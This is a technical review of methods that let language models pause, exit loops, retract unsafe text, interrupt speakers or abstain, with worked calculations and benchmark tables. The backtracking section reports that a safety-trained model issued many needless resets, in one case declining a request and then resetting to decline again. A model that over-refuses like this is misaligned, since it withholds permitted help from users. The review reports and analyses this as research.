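Each score with pauses is the better of two results, one with 10 pauses and one with 50, which slightly favours the method. The gain on SQuAD is far larger than the variation between runs, but the one-point gain on GSM8K is not. The smaller model improved on six of the nine tasks, but not on SQuAD.

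A model apparently has to learn to use the extra computation. Training with pauses only in finetuning helped less than training with them in both pretraining and finetuning, and it lowered two of the scores. Adding 10 or 50 full stops to an ordinary model's prompt gave no gain. The model trained with pauses in both stages did much worse when it was run without them.

*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) added a pause at every token during pretraining, which raised a combined benchmark score from 0.327 to 0.347 after 100 billion tokens. An ordinary model trained on 150 billion tokens, with about the same total computation, did equally well. Introducing the pauses partway through training gave the same score with 1.14 to 1.33 times the computation of the ordinary 100-billion-token run.

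### A "don't know" output that requests more time

With Goyal's method, the researcher sets the number of pauses. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the pauses in the loss, so the model learns to write them itself. In *Catch Your Breath* (2025), Galashov, Jones and colleagues trained a model to use pauses only where they improve its prediction.

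Their model has up to four steps to predict each token, the first at the ordinary position and the others at three pauses. At step i, it gives probability dᵢ to a special "don't know" output, which postpones the answer to the next step. The probability of answering at step i is

P(i) = (1 − dᵢ) · d₁ · d₂ · … · dᵢ₋₁

If d is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 at the first three steps, the model answers at those steps with probability 0.4, 0.3 and 0.24. The remaining 0.06 goes to step four, where the method fixes d at zero. In the main version, the loss for a token is

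loss = −log Σᵢ P(i) · tᵢ

where tᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at step i. Postponing lowers the loss only if later steps predict the token better.

Galashov and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on web text. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 49.2% without pauses, 52.7% with pauses and ordinary training, and 54.0% with pauses and the new loss. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 47.6%, 53.2% and 53.9%. Pauses helped even though the model had been pretrained without them, unlike in most of Goyal's results. Galashov and colleagues suggest this is because they put pauses after every token and made each pause in a row distinct from the others.

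The "don't know" output mostly depends on how hard the next word is to predict. It triggered few pauses after "isn" and "didn", which have an obvious continuation, and many after plural nouns such as "students". Neither kind of word suggests that anything is wrong with the text. Despite its name, the output also never lets the model leave a question unanswered, because the model has to produce a token at the fourth step.

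### Adaptive Computation Time

The idea of learning when to stop computing is older than today's language models. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network update its hidden state several times for each input. After update n, a halting unit computes a number hₙ between 0 and 1 from the hidden state. The network stops at the first step N at which the total reaches a threshold:

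h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N ≥ 1 − ε, with ε = 0.01

The final output is a weighted average of the outputs at all the steps. The earlier steps have weights h₁ to h_N₋₁, and the last step has the remainder, R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h_N₋₁).

Suppose that over three steps the halting unit outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the network assigns the right answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Probability of right answer |
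|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 3, so N = 3 and R = 0.3. If we treat the outputs as probabilities, their weighted average is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.70.

Graves expects that a network with no time penalty would compute for as long as possible, since this avoids making predictions and incurring errors, so he adds a penalty of τ(N + R) to the loss. With τ = 0.01, the penalty here is 0.033. If the second halting value were 0.8, the network would stop after two steps and the penalty would fall to 0.028. But the average probability would also fall, from 0.70 to 0.64, raising the prediction loss from 0.36 to 0.45, so training would favour the third step.

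On one task, the network had to decide whether a list of up to 64 values contained an odd number of ones. Adaptive computation cut its error rate from almost 40% to less than 5% when τ was 0.03 or lower. On Wikipedia text, the method gave no large gain. The network computed for longest at points where the next character was hard to predict, such as the spaces between words.

The behavior a halting unit learns depends closely on how the penalty for computation is defined. Graves reports that when the penalty was the expected number of steps, the network learned to set its first halting value just below the threshold. This kept the penalty low, but the network continued for many more steps and made its last outputs large enough to dominate the average.

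*PonderNet* (2021) treats each halting value as the probability of stopping now, given that the network hasn't stopped already. With halting values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.2, at step 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and at step 3 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Training minimises the average loss over the stopping points, weighted by these probabilities, plus a penalty when these probabilities differ from a preset distribution that favours early stops.

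### Looped language models

Several recent transformer language models use a similar rule. A looped model passes its hidden states through the same stack of layers several times before it predicts a token, which gives it more sequential computation without more parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and loop up to four times.

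After each loop, an exit gate computes a stopping probability from the hidden state. The model exits once the cumulative probability passes a threshold. With the values from the earlier example, the cumulative probability is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84 after the first three loops, and the fourth loop receives the remaining 0.16. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would exit after two loops.

Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate together with the model, then froze the model and trained the gate alone. In the second stage, they compared the next-token loss before and after each loop. The gate's target probability for continuing is

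w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

where I is the fall in the loss, or zero if it rose, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A fall of 0.1 gives w = 0.99. With no improvement at all, w is still 0.44, so even then the target is only a mild preference for exiting.

With all four loops, the smaller Ouro model scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model almost three times its size. It scored lower on MMLU, with 67.4% against 73.2%. These scores show the value of looping but not of the exit gate, because the model always used four loops.

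Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested the gate itself in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. The table shows results for the smaller Ouro model on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, four loops | Accuracy, with gate | Average loops with gate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.0% | 82.4% | 2.53 | 1.58× |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 59.5% | 2.65 | 1.51× |
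| OpenBookQA | 43.0% | 42.0% | 2.80 | 1.43× |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.6% | 75.1% | 3.23 | 1.24× |

The gate saves time and loses little accuracy, but simpler rules often do about as well. Popescu and colleagues also tried exiting when the model was confident enough in its top token, or when the hidden state had almost stopped changing. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best of these rules was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven. Many of the differences were small, and each came from a single run.

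Small models trained on arithmetic modulo 23 reached 99% accuracy when a simple confidence rule decided when to stop looping, using an average of about 1.5 of six possible loops. Models trained together with a gate never reached 99%. Popescu and colleagues attribute this to the gate both choosing when to exit and determining how much each loop counts in the training loss. A new gate worked well when it was fitted to the frozen hidden states of a model trained without one.

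Two other results support exiting at different depths for different inputs. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), Ouro was more accurate on GSM8K with its gate than with a fixed number of loops, at every average depth tested. *RecurTrace* (2026) reports that a model with a single-layer halting unit answered 1,366 of 2,400 maths questions correctly, compared with 1,313 at the best fixed depth with the same average computation.

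### Halting computation and halting generation

An exit gate resembles a probe whose output directly changes what the model does next. It reads the hidden state, often through a single linear layer. The methods differ in who or what ends the computation, but they all end it by producing an output.

| Method | What ends the computation | What training rewards | At the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
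| Pause tokens | A number set by the researcher | Predicting the correct token | The model answers |
| Catch Your Breath | A low "don't know" probability | Predicting the correct token at the chosen step | The model answers |
| Adaptive Computation Time | A total of halting values | Low error and few steps | The network gives its averaged output |
| Ouro | A cumulative exit probability | Exiting when another loop barely helps | The model predicts a token |

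In Ouro, the exit probabilities over the four loops always add up to one, so no probability is left for producing nothing. If the gate gives only a 0.05 chance of exiting after each of the first three loops, the fourth loop gets the remaining 86%, and the model then predicts a token as usual. That token can be the end token, but the gate has no special influence on whether it is.

A confident mistake may get less computation than a correct but difficult step. Suppose a model has written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the next words are easy to predict. Another loop would hardly lower the loss, so the gate learns to exit early. During a hard multiplication, more loops may keep lowering the loss, so the gate learns to continue even though the model has made no mistake.

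### What would have to change

The simplest change would be to let the model halt the response if it still hasn't exited after the last loop. With an exit probability of 0.05 after each of four loops, it would halt 81% of the time. But the model would halt mainly on difficult tokens and miss the sentence about Sydney, so the unit would also need different training.

A better design might keep the exit gate and add a second unit that reads the same hidden state. Developers would train this unit on consistent and inconsistent prefixes, and its output would raise the score of the end token or a retraction token. The training examples would have to include the model's own mistakes, since models detect planted errors much more easily than their own. False alarms would do more harm than a gate exiting too early, which may spoil only one token.

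Whether looping makes inconsistencies easier to detect is an open question. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tracks the hidden states of eight looped models across loops to see whether the states settle and whether a disturbance in the prompt fades or grows, questions it describes as largely unexplored. Slow settling would be an ambiguous sign of inconsistency, because Popescu and colleagues found that hidden states also settle more slowly on harder arithmetic.

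Rewarding a looped model for halting would also raise a practical problem. When Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro, they found that fast generation software is built for models in which every token takes the same path, but early exits make the paths differ. Neither of their two workarounds improved the model.

None of these studies trained an exit unit on inconsistencies, so the idea appears untested. *Architectural Proprioception in State Space Models* (2026) comes closest, with a language model that carries a hidden state of fixed size from token to token. Its halting unit sometimes fired while the state was cycling, before the model had reached the correct answer. A second unit, the "confusion head", learned to detect these false stops. It caught 97.8% of them, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. Letting it override the halting unit raised accuracy from 51.7% to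 73.6%. The confusion head therefore responds to something going wrong, but it keeps the model running instead of stopping it.

A separate check can withhold an answer without changing the model's layers. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a language model first checks the facts of a tax case for contradictions, and a program blocks the answer if the model reports one. GPT-5 mini flagged 77.2% of 108 contradictory cases and 5.5% of the sound ones, and Qwen3.7-Plus flagged 75.3% and 0.7%. This check needs an extra run of the model and looks for contradictions in the input, not in the text the model is writing.

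## Special tokens for retracting and interrupting

An exit gate in a looped model ends the computation for one token, but the model still has to write something. Other researchers have given models a halting action by adding special tokens that a model can emit to withdraw text it has already written. Most of these models learn to withdraw unsafe text rather than inconsistent text, so it is unclear how much of the method carries over to inconsistencies. A related group of models learns to interrupt someone else.

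### Backspace as an action

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) treats writing as a series of actions. Each action either adds a token to the text or, with a backspace token, deletes the last one. The actions "a", "b", backspace, "c" produce the text "ac".

The model learns by imitation, with the training text as the example to follow. The ordinary loss covers only text that people wrote. SequenceMatch also has the model generate text during training, then compares how often each combination of text and next action occurs in the two collections. If d is the frequency of a combination in the training data and m its frequency in the model's text, the difference to be reduced is essentially

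D = Σ (d − a)² / a, where a = (d + m) / 2

Suppose that 90% of the model's text resembles the data and 10% is gibberish that never occurs in the data. The gibberish adds 0.05 to D, while the rest adds only 0.003. Deleting an unlikely token can therefore lower D more than continuing after it. To show the model how the backspace works, Cundy and Ermon also insert random tokens into the training text, each followed by a backspace.

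Deleting the last token takes little computation in a transformer. The serving software caches intermediate results for every token, and these depend only on that token and earlier ones. After a backspace, the software drops the last entry and the rest remain valid. Changing token 400 of a 1,000-token text would invalidate 601 entries. Training is slower, at 8.1 seconds per step on long texts compared with 1.5 seconds for the ordinary loss.

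Cundy and Ermon finetuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases. The model became more accurate than one trained with the ordinary loss, especially when the inserted errors were digits rather than random tokens. They then planted wrong digits in four solutions. The model deleted the first wrong digits every time and reached the right answer in two cases. (The paper counts three, but one of those answers is 4417 where the correct sum is 4407.)

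On web text, SequenceMatch raised a score for similarity to human writing from 0.85 to 0.91. A model trained on the same kind of backspace examples with the ordinary loss scored 0.84, so adding the backspace token was not enough to improve the score.

The backspace responds to unlikely text, which isn't always wrong. In one test, the researchers replaced the last token of several passages with a random one, which the model usually deleted at once. But when "operations" followed "A recount is not automatic," the model kept the word and attributed the sentence to an "operations manager". The model could likewise keep a false statement that is fluent.

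Deletion also removes the evidence of the mistake. After a backspace, the prefix is exactly what it was before the deleted token, so always picking the top-scoring action would make the model write and delete the same token indefinitely. Random sampling avoids this loop, but a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed. If the wrong token has a 60% chance and the model always deletes it, the right one takes 2.5 attempts on average.

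### A reset token that keeps the withdrawn text

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) use a reset token with which the model withdraws its whole response so far and starts again. The withdrawn text stays in the context, where it can help the model write a better replacement, but the user sees only what comes after the token.

Training has two stages. In the first, each example contains a prompt, the beginning of an unsafe response, the reset token and a safe response. The loss leaves out the unsafe beginning, so the model learns to retract it but not to write it. In the second stage, the model learns to prefer one response over another, using two kinds of pair:

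- An unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe response is better than the full unsafe response.
- A safe response without a reset is better than a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe response.

The first stage had little effect by itself. On prompts that test safety, Llama-3-8B used the reset token 0.2% of the time after the first stage and 49.9% after the second. The table compares the fully trained models with models trained on the same data without resets. It shows unsafe responses as a share of 1,033 prompts and helpfulness as a score out of 10 on a separate test.

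| Model | Unsafe, no reset | Unsafe, with reset | Helpfulness, no reset | Helpfulness, with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 |

The paper's abstract describes the Llama model as four times safer, using a baseline of 6.1%. But the detailed results give a baseline of 5.2%, which makes the model about 3.5 times safer.

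Many of the resets were false alarms. If the new Llama model's first drafts were unsafe as often as the ordinary model's responses, about nine in ten resets withdrew safe text. In one example, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, then reset and declined again. The second kind of training pair may be partly responsible, because its rejected response contains both a needless reset and unsafe text, so a model can learn to avoid the unsafe text without learning to avoid the reset. Zhang and colleagues mentioned a pair that would isolate the needless reset but did not try it.

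These false alarms do little harm because the model still answers. On the safety prompts, they contributed to an average delay of one second before the first useful token and a 12% drop in the rate of useful output. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

An operator can also make resets rarer by subtracting a fixed number from the reset token's score. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay with little loss of safety, while subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe responses. This is good causal evidence that the resets themselves make the output safer, because the model's parameters were the same in each case.

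### Withdrawing one passage

A full reset can discard pages of good code because of one offensive comment. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, therefore trained models to repair a single passage. After writing something unsafe, the model produces a backtrack token, an exact copy of the unsafe passage, a replace token and a new passage, then continues the response. Each kind of violation has its own tokens, so an operator can adjust the sensitivity to each kind separately.

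The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B on 100 responses that already had harmful text in the middle. The ordinary model continued unsafely in 52% of cases, a model with a reset method in 45%, and the BSAFE model in 9%. The reset method came from another research group, so the comparison doesn't directly test the reset token described above.

Scores on two maths tests hardly changed, which Sel and colleagues took as evidence that the training had not made the model less useful. But the training data included practice questions for both tests, so those scores could easily hold steady even if the model got worse at other tasks.

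A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), did find a decline. When a stronger model compared answers to chat questions, it preferred those of a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data 28.2% of the time and those of a standard model 71.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the generated training examples, which were generic and of lower quality. The examples also came from a single model, so they could differ from what the model being trained would naturally write.

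To address this, they inserted a harmful passage into a good answer from the model they were going to train. The original answer provides both the point to return to and the right continuation. With this data, the trained model won 49.4% of comparisons and the standard model 50.6%.

They also replaced the copied passage with a token that gives the number of tokens to withdraw. The software removes those tokens from the user's view, but the model's context keeps them, as with the reset token.

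### Practising on the model's own violations

Because the inserted passages were not the model's own mistakes, Sel and colleagues added reinforcement learning. The model writes complete responses, and a second language model, the critic, checks them for violations. The critic also checks whether each retraction was necessary and whether the repair worked.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
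| Writes a safe response without backtracking | +1 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |
| Withdraws a violation and continues well | +1 |
| Withdraws a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Withdraws a passage that was safe | −0.5 |

These values determine how sure the model should be before it backtracks. Let q be the chance that a passage is unsafe, and suppose that repairs succeed 90% of the time and the rest of the response is safe. The average rewards are

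backtracking: q(0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2) − 0.5(1 − q) = 1.38q − 0.5

continuing: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Backtracking earns more once q exceeds about 44%. A larger penalty for needless retractions would raise that threshold.

Before this training, five models answered 24% to 28% of harmful requests unsafely. Finetuning on inserted passages lowered the rate to between 14% and 17%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 1% or 2%. When the researchers inserted harmful material partway through a response, finetuning alone gave rates of 3% to 6%, and reinforcement learning brought no clear further improvement. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on its own output, therefore helped mainly when the model had to deal with its own violations.

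The researchers also blocked the backtracking tokens in one of the trained models. Its rate of unsafe responses rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the ordinary model's 24%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from retracting unsafe text, and only a small part from avoiding it. The reward helps explain this, because a response that repairs a violation gets the same reward as one that never contained a violation. The synthetic maths experiments did not include this test.

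The critic doesn't have to be nearly perfect. The main critic was about 98% accurate on 100 test responses, but with an 82% accurate critic, the rate of unsafe responses was still only 2% to 4%. The paper gives no rate for needless retractions, although scores on general knowledge and maths tests stayed almost the same.

### What carries over to inconsistencies

These systems link detection to action, which ordinary models may not do. Training on resets teaches the model to raise the reset token's score after unsafe text, and the software then acts on the token. For unsafe content, this comes close to a complete stop signal, although none of the three safety studies examined the hidden states for what triggers the token.

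The tokens could also be used for content that isn't unsafe, but the difficulty is recognising when to use them. A reader can often tell that a passage is offensive from the passage alone, whereas a model has to compare "The meeting is on Thursday" with the prompt to notice that the meeting was set for Tuesday. Zhang and colleagues caution that hallucinations and reasoning errors may be harder to recognise than unsafe text.

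Training also needs a critic that can label inconsistencies. A program can do this for arithmetic, and a language model could probably do it for many conflicts with the prompt. The result with the weaker critic is encouraging, but that critic's errors may have been fairly random. A critic with the same factual errors as the trained model would miss the same false statements every time.

The model must also identify how much text to withdraw. An offensive comment is usually confined to one passage, but a faulty assumption can affect pages of reasoning before it produces a visible contradiction. A special token that withdraws the last 20 tokens would then remove the contradiction but leave the assumption. Probes have so far been poor at locating the failing step.

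A model can nearly always replace unsafe text with a refusal or a harmless alternative, but a model that retracts a wrong date may be unable to produce the right one. Unless it is trained to decline in such cases, it could replace one wrong date with another.

### Interrupting a spoken solution

Models that interrupt other speakers come closer to detecting inconsistencies. *SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a speech model to listen to someone solving a maths problem aloud and interrupt at the first mistake. The model receives the speech in four-second pieces. While the person speaks the next piece, the model writes silent reasoning about what it has heard so far. If it finds an error, it ends that reasoning with an interrupt token and explains the error aloud.

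The listener runs alongside the speaker and can interrupt the speaker, much like the separate stop process in the psychological model of human inhibition. In one example, the listener had calculated the number of petunias in a problem before the speaker reached that step. When the speaker gave 25, the listener compared this with its own result and interrupted.

The test used 1,280 correct and 1,140 incorrect solutions, written by two older Llama models and read aloud by a speech generator, so no real students took part. The table compares SHANKS with a version that decides without reasoning and with one that transcribes the speech and passes it to a text model that reasons better. An interruption counted as valid if GPT-4o judged that it correctly identified a mistake or something unclear.

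| System | Wrong solutions interrupted | Correct solutions interrupted | Valid share of interruptions on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 13.8% | 1.4% | 26.8% |
| SHANKS | 84.8% | 30.6% | 63.9% |
| SHANKS with transcription | 86.1% | 24.9% | 78.3% |

SHANKS interrupts far more of the wrong solutions, partly because it interrupts more often overall. The measure d′, which corrects for this tendency, rises from 1.11 without reasoning to 1.54 with it, and to 1.76 with the stronger text model. So reasoning improves detection, but by less than the increase from 13.8% to 84.8% of wrong solutions interrupted suggests.

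An interruption can also come at the wrong place or for the wrong reason. SHANKS made valid interruptions in only about 54% of the wrong solutions. It also interrupted some correct solutions, and GPT-4o judged about a quarter of those interruptions valid because some of the solutions reached the right answer through odd or ambiguous steps. The remaining interruptions, in about 23% of the correct solutions, were unfounded.

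Nearly half of the test solutions were wrong. If only one in ten were wrong, then out of 1,000 solutions SHANKS would interrupt about 85 of the 100 wrong ones and 275 of the 900 correct ones. Chiang and colleagues let users and operators decide whether to turn interruption on.

SHANKS makes fewer false interruptions when it waits for longer pieces of a solution. With three-second pieces, it interrupted 41.1% of correct solutions, and it interrupted wrong ones an average of 1.6 seconds after the first error. With five-second pieces, it interrupted 26.9% of correct solutions, but the average delay on wrong ones rose to 8.2 seconds. It interrupted between 83% and 89% of wrong solutions in both cases.

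These rates probably overestimate how well the same model would catch its own errors. The solutions came from other models, whose mistakes the listener might not make, and models often correct an error in a user's message that they would not correct in their own reply. If the listener had miscounted the petunias in the same way, its silent calculation would have matched the speaker's.

### Agents that interrupt too early

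*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) studies conversations in which one language model receives another's message in pieces and decides after each piece whether to interrupt. The listener usually interrupts because it has received enough of the message, so the study measures the timing of interruptions rather than error detection.

In a word-guessing game, one model describes a secret word and another, the listener, tries to guess it. The table gives the results for a listener with 8 billion parameters, along with results from a task in which three models schedule meetings.

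| Method | Words guessed | Tokens | Meetings scheduled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 74.3% | 346 | 27.3% | 1,361 |
| No interruptions, concise speaker | 75.3% | 277 | 25.7% | 1,155 |
| Random interruptions | 71.0% | 360 | 19.7% | 1,760 |
| Listener prompted to decide | 50.0% | 461 | 20.0% | 1,778 |
| Listener trained to decide | 74.3% | 262 | 30.7% | 1,042 |

Prompted listeners interrupted before they had enough information. In the guessing game, they did worse than listeners that interrupted at random, and they used more tokens than listeners that never interrupted because they needed extra rounds. The comparison reports success and token use, not hits and false interruptions, but it shows that a model can use an interrupt action badly.

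The researchers corrected the timing by finetuning the listener. They simulated how a conversation would continue after an interruption at each possible point, and labelled a point as good if interrupting there saved tokens without making the result worse. After finetuning on these labels, the listener kept or improved the success rates and used fewer tokens, although asking the speaker to be concise saved nearly as many in the guessing game.

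Researchers could label retractions in the same way. At each step of a solution, they could have the model continue several times from the existing text and several times after retracting the last passage. If four of ten ordinary continuations reached the right answer and eight of ten did so after a retraction, they would label the step as a good place to retract. Nobody would need to identify the error, but the method would require many extra runs and a reliable way to check the final answers.

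## Training a model to stop early or decline

A model that can't find the right answer will decline only if training has made it more likely to decline than to guess again, but most training and testing favours guessing.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A student with any chance of guessing right should guess. In their example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

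Some wrong answers originate in pretraining, because a model has little basis for predicting a fact that follows no pattern and that it has seen only once or never. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. A program that answered only a fixed list of questions from stored answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything.

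But later training and testing usually give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test has only two possible scores and "I don't know" gets the lower one, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked are scored this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but the scoring guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented details.

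Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time. If only correct answers count, the model that guesses scores 70 and the one that abstains scores 60, even though the guesser gave 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

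p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3, which is 0.2 at p = 0.8 and −0.2 at p = 0.7. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.) In the example above, the model that abstains still scores 60, while the one that guesses gains 70 points and loses 90, for a score of −20.

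Earlier tests have also penalised errors, but mostly without telling the model how large the penalty is. Which model scores best then depends on the penalty, because a stricter one favours models that decline more often. If the instructions state the threshold, the same model can adjust to each one and do best under all of them. Kalai and colleagues want to add these thresholds to established benchmarks, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

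To use the rule, a model must be able to estimate p. After pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but reinforcement learning can weaken that match.

When a model is partway through a solution, the best choice also depends on whether it could detect an error later. Suppose t is 0.75, so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, and the solution has a 60% chance of turning out right. If the model will answer regardless, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline now. If it can finish and then tell reliably whether the solution is right, it can answer only when it is, for an expected score of 0.6. A model that detects its errors well should therefore continue in some cases where other models should stop.

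### A refusal that is on by default

Some models already decline questions about people they don't recognise. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model, does this. When the researchers gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

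In the chat, the apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in conversations between a user and an assistant turn this group on directly, so the model tends to decline by default. Another group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens this tendency and also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". Anthropic tested this explanation by changing the features. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

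The suppression can also happen by mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when Anthropic suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

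A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Let f measure how familiar a name is, from 0 to 1. Suppose declining scores 3 − 4f and answering scores 1.

| Name | Familiarity | Score for declining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 3 | Declines |
| Karpathy | 0.6 | 0.6 | Answers |
| Jordan | 1 | −1 | Answers |

The calculation does not depend on whether the model can name one of Karpathy's papers. Its numbers are invented, but Anthropic's explanation is similar. The model apparently recognises the name and wrongly treats that as a sign that it can answer correctly.

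Anthropic needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity to get these effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

An "I don't know" signal can also get stronger when the model knows the answer. Another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes this happening when a model played a child, although it could normally answer the question. This may suit the role, but it means the signal doesn't measure only the model's knowledge.

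The traced circuit can make the model decline, but it detects unfamiliar topics rather than inconsistencies, and it acts before the answer begins. In the Karpathy case, the model had already started to answer when it wrote the wrong title, and a second check at that point would have needed a different signal.

### Training on answers that stop before the first error

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a way to train models to stop partway, by writing "Unsure from here" at the point where their own solutions tend to fail. The training examples are made from the model's own attempts in four steps:

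1. The pretrained model answers a question after seeing four examples of questions with answers.
2. A program or another language model splits the answer into fragments, such as single facts, steps of reasoning or lines of code.
3. Llama3-405B, a larger model, compares the fragments with a correct answer or, for biographies, with the person's Wikipedia article.
4. For maths, medicine and code, the software replaces the first wrong fragment and everything after it with "Unsure from here". For biographies, where the facts don't depend on each other, it deletes only the wrong ones.

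In one example, the problem is to find what fraction of a rectangle's area a triangle occupies when both have a base of 8 and a height of 5. The first three steps of a model's attempt give the area formula, the triangle's area of 20 square units and the rectangle's area of 40. The next step gives the fraction as "20 square units". The training example would keep the first three steps and end with "Unsure from here".

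The method uses two measures. Correctness is the share of the fragments written that are right. Completeness is the number of right fragments divided by the number that a full answer needs. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × correctness × completeness / (correctness + completeness)

F1 is highest when the model stops immediately before the error. If a full answer needs four steps, the attempt with the wrong last step scores 75% on both correctness and completeness, for an F1 of 0.75. Stopping after the third step raises correctness to 100% and F1 to 0.86. Stopping after the second step also gives 100% correctness, but completeness drops to 50% and F1 to 0.67.

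A setting called α controls how cautious the trained model is. The researchers sampled five attempts at each question, ranked them by correctness and built the training example from one of them. A low α selects a weaker attempt, so the example stops earlier. For the triangle question, the example at α = 0.4 stops after the triangle's area, at 0.6 it stops after the rectangle's area, and at 0.8 it contains the full solution. (The paper's formula and its account of the experiments disagree slightly about which attempt each setting selects.)

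### How much correct material the model gives up

The researchers used the most cautious setting to train a Llama3-70B model on biographies, competition maths, medical questions and coding. Its average correctness was 87%, compared with 51% for a model trained on the standard answers. Its average completeness was 25%. The abstract's completeness figure of 53% is relative to the standard model, whose completeness must therefore have been about 47%.

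By these averages, for every 100 fragments that full answers would need, the standard model writes roughly 47 right ones and 45 wrong ones, while the cautious model writes about 25 right and 4 wrong. The cautious model therefore writes about 22 fewer right fragments and 41 fewer wrong ones. If each fragment were scored as a separate question under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, the cautious model would score higher at thresholds above about 0.35.

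The table gives F1 scores for Llama3-70B models trained on each task separately. Random trimming removes fragments from the end of the training answers until their average length matches HALT's. The all-or-nothing method teaches the model either to answer a question completely or to decline it.

| Task | Standard training | Random trimming | All or nothing | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
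| Competition maths | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Medical questions | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

HALT has a clear lead only on biographies. On the other tasks, its gain in correctness roughly balances its loss in completeness. When completeness is measured against what the pretrained model got right, HALT scores 0.68 to 0.88, compared with 0.35 to 0.87 for standard training. But that measure favours HALT, because its training examples contain only what the pretrained model got right.

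Overall, a language model that judged whole replies slightly preferred HALT's to the original model's. It chose HALT's in 66% of decided comparisons on biographies, but in only 42% to 45% on the other tasks.

The labels also contain errors. The researchers checked 300 answers per task by hand and found that Llama3-405B misplaced the first error by an average of 0.63 steps in maths answers averaging 5.5 steps, and by 1.14 lines in code answers averaging 7.85 lines. If the label comes too late, the training example contains a mistake. If it comes too early, the model learns to stop at a step it can do correctly.

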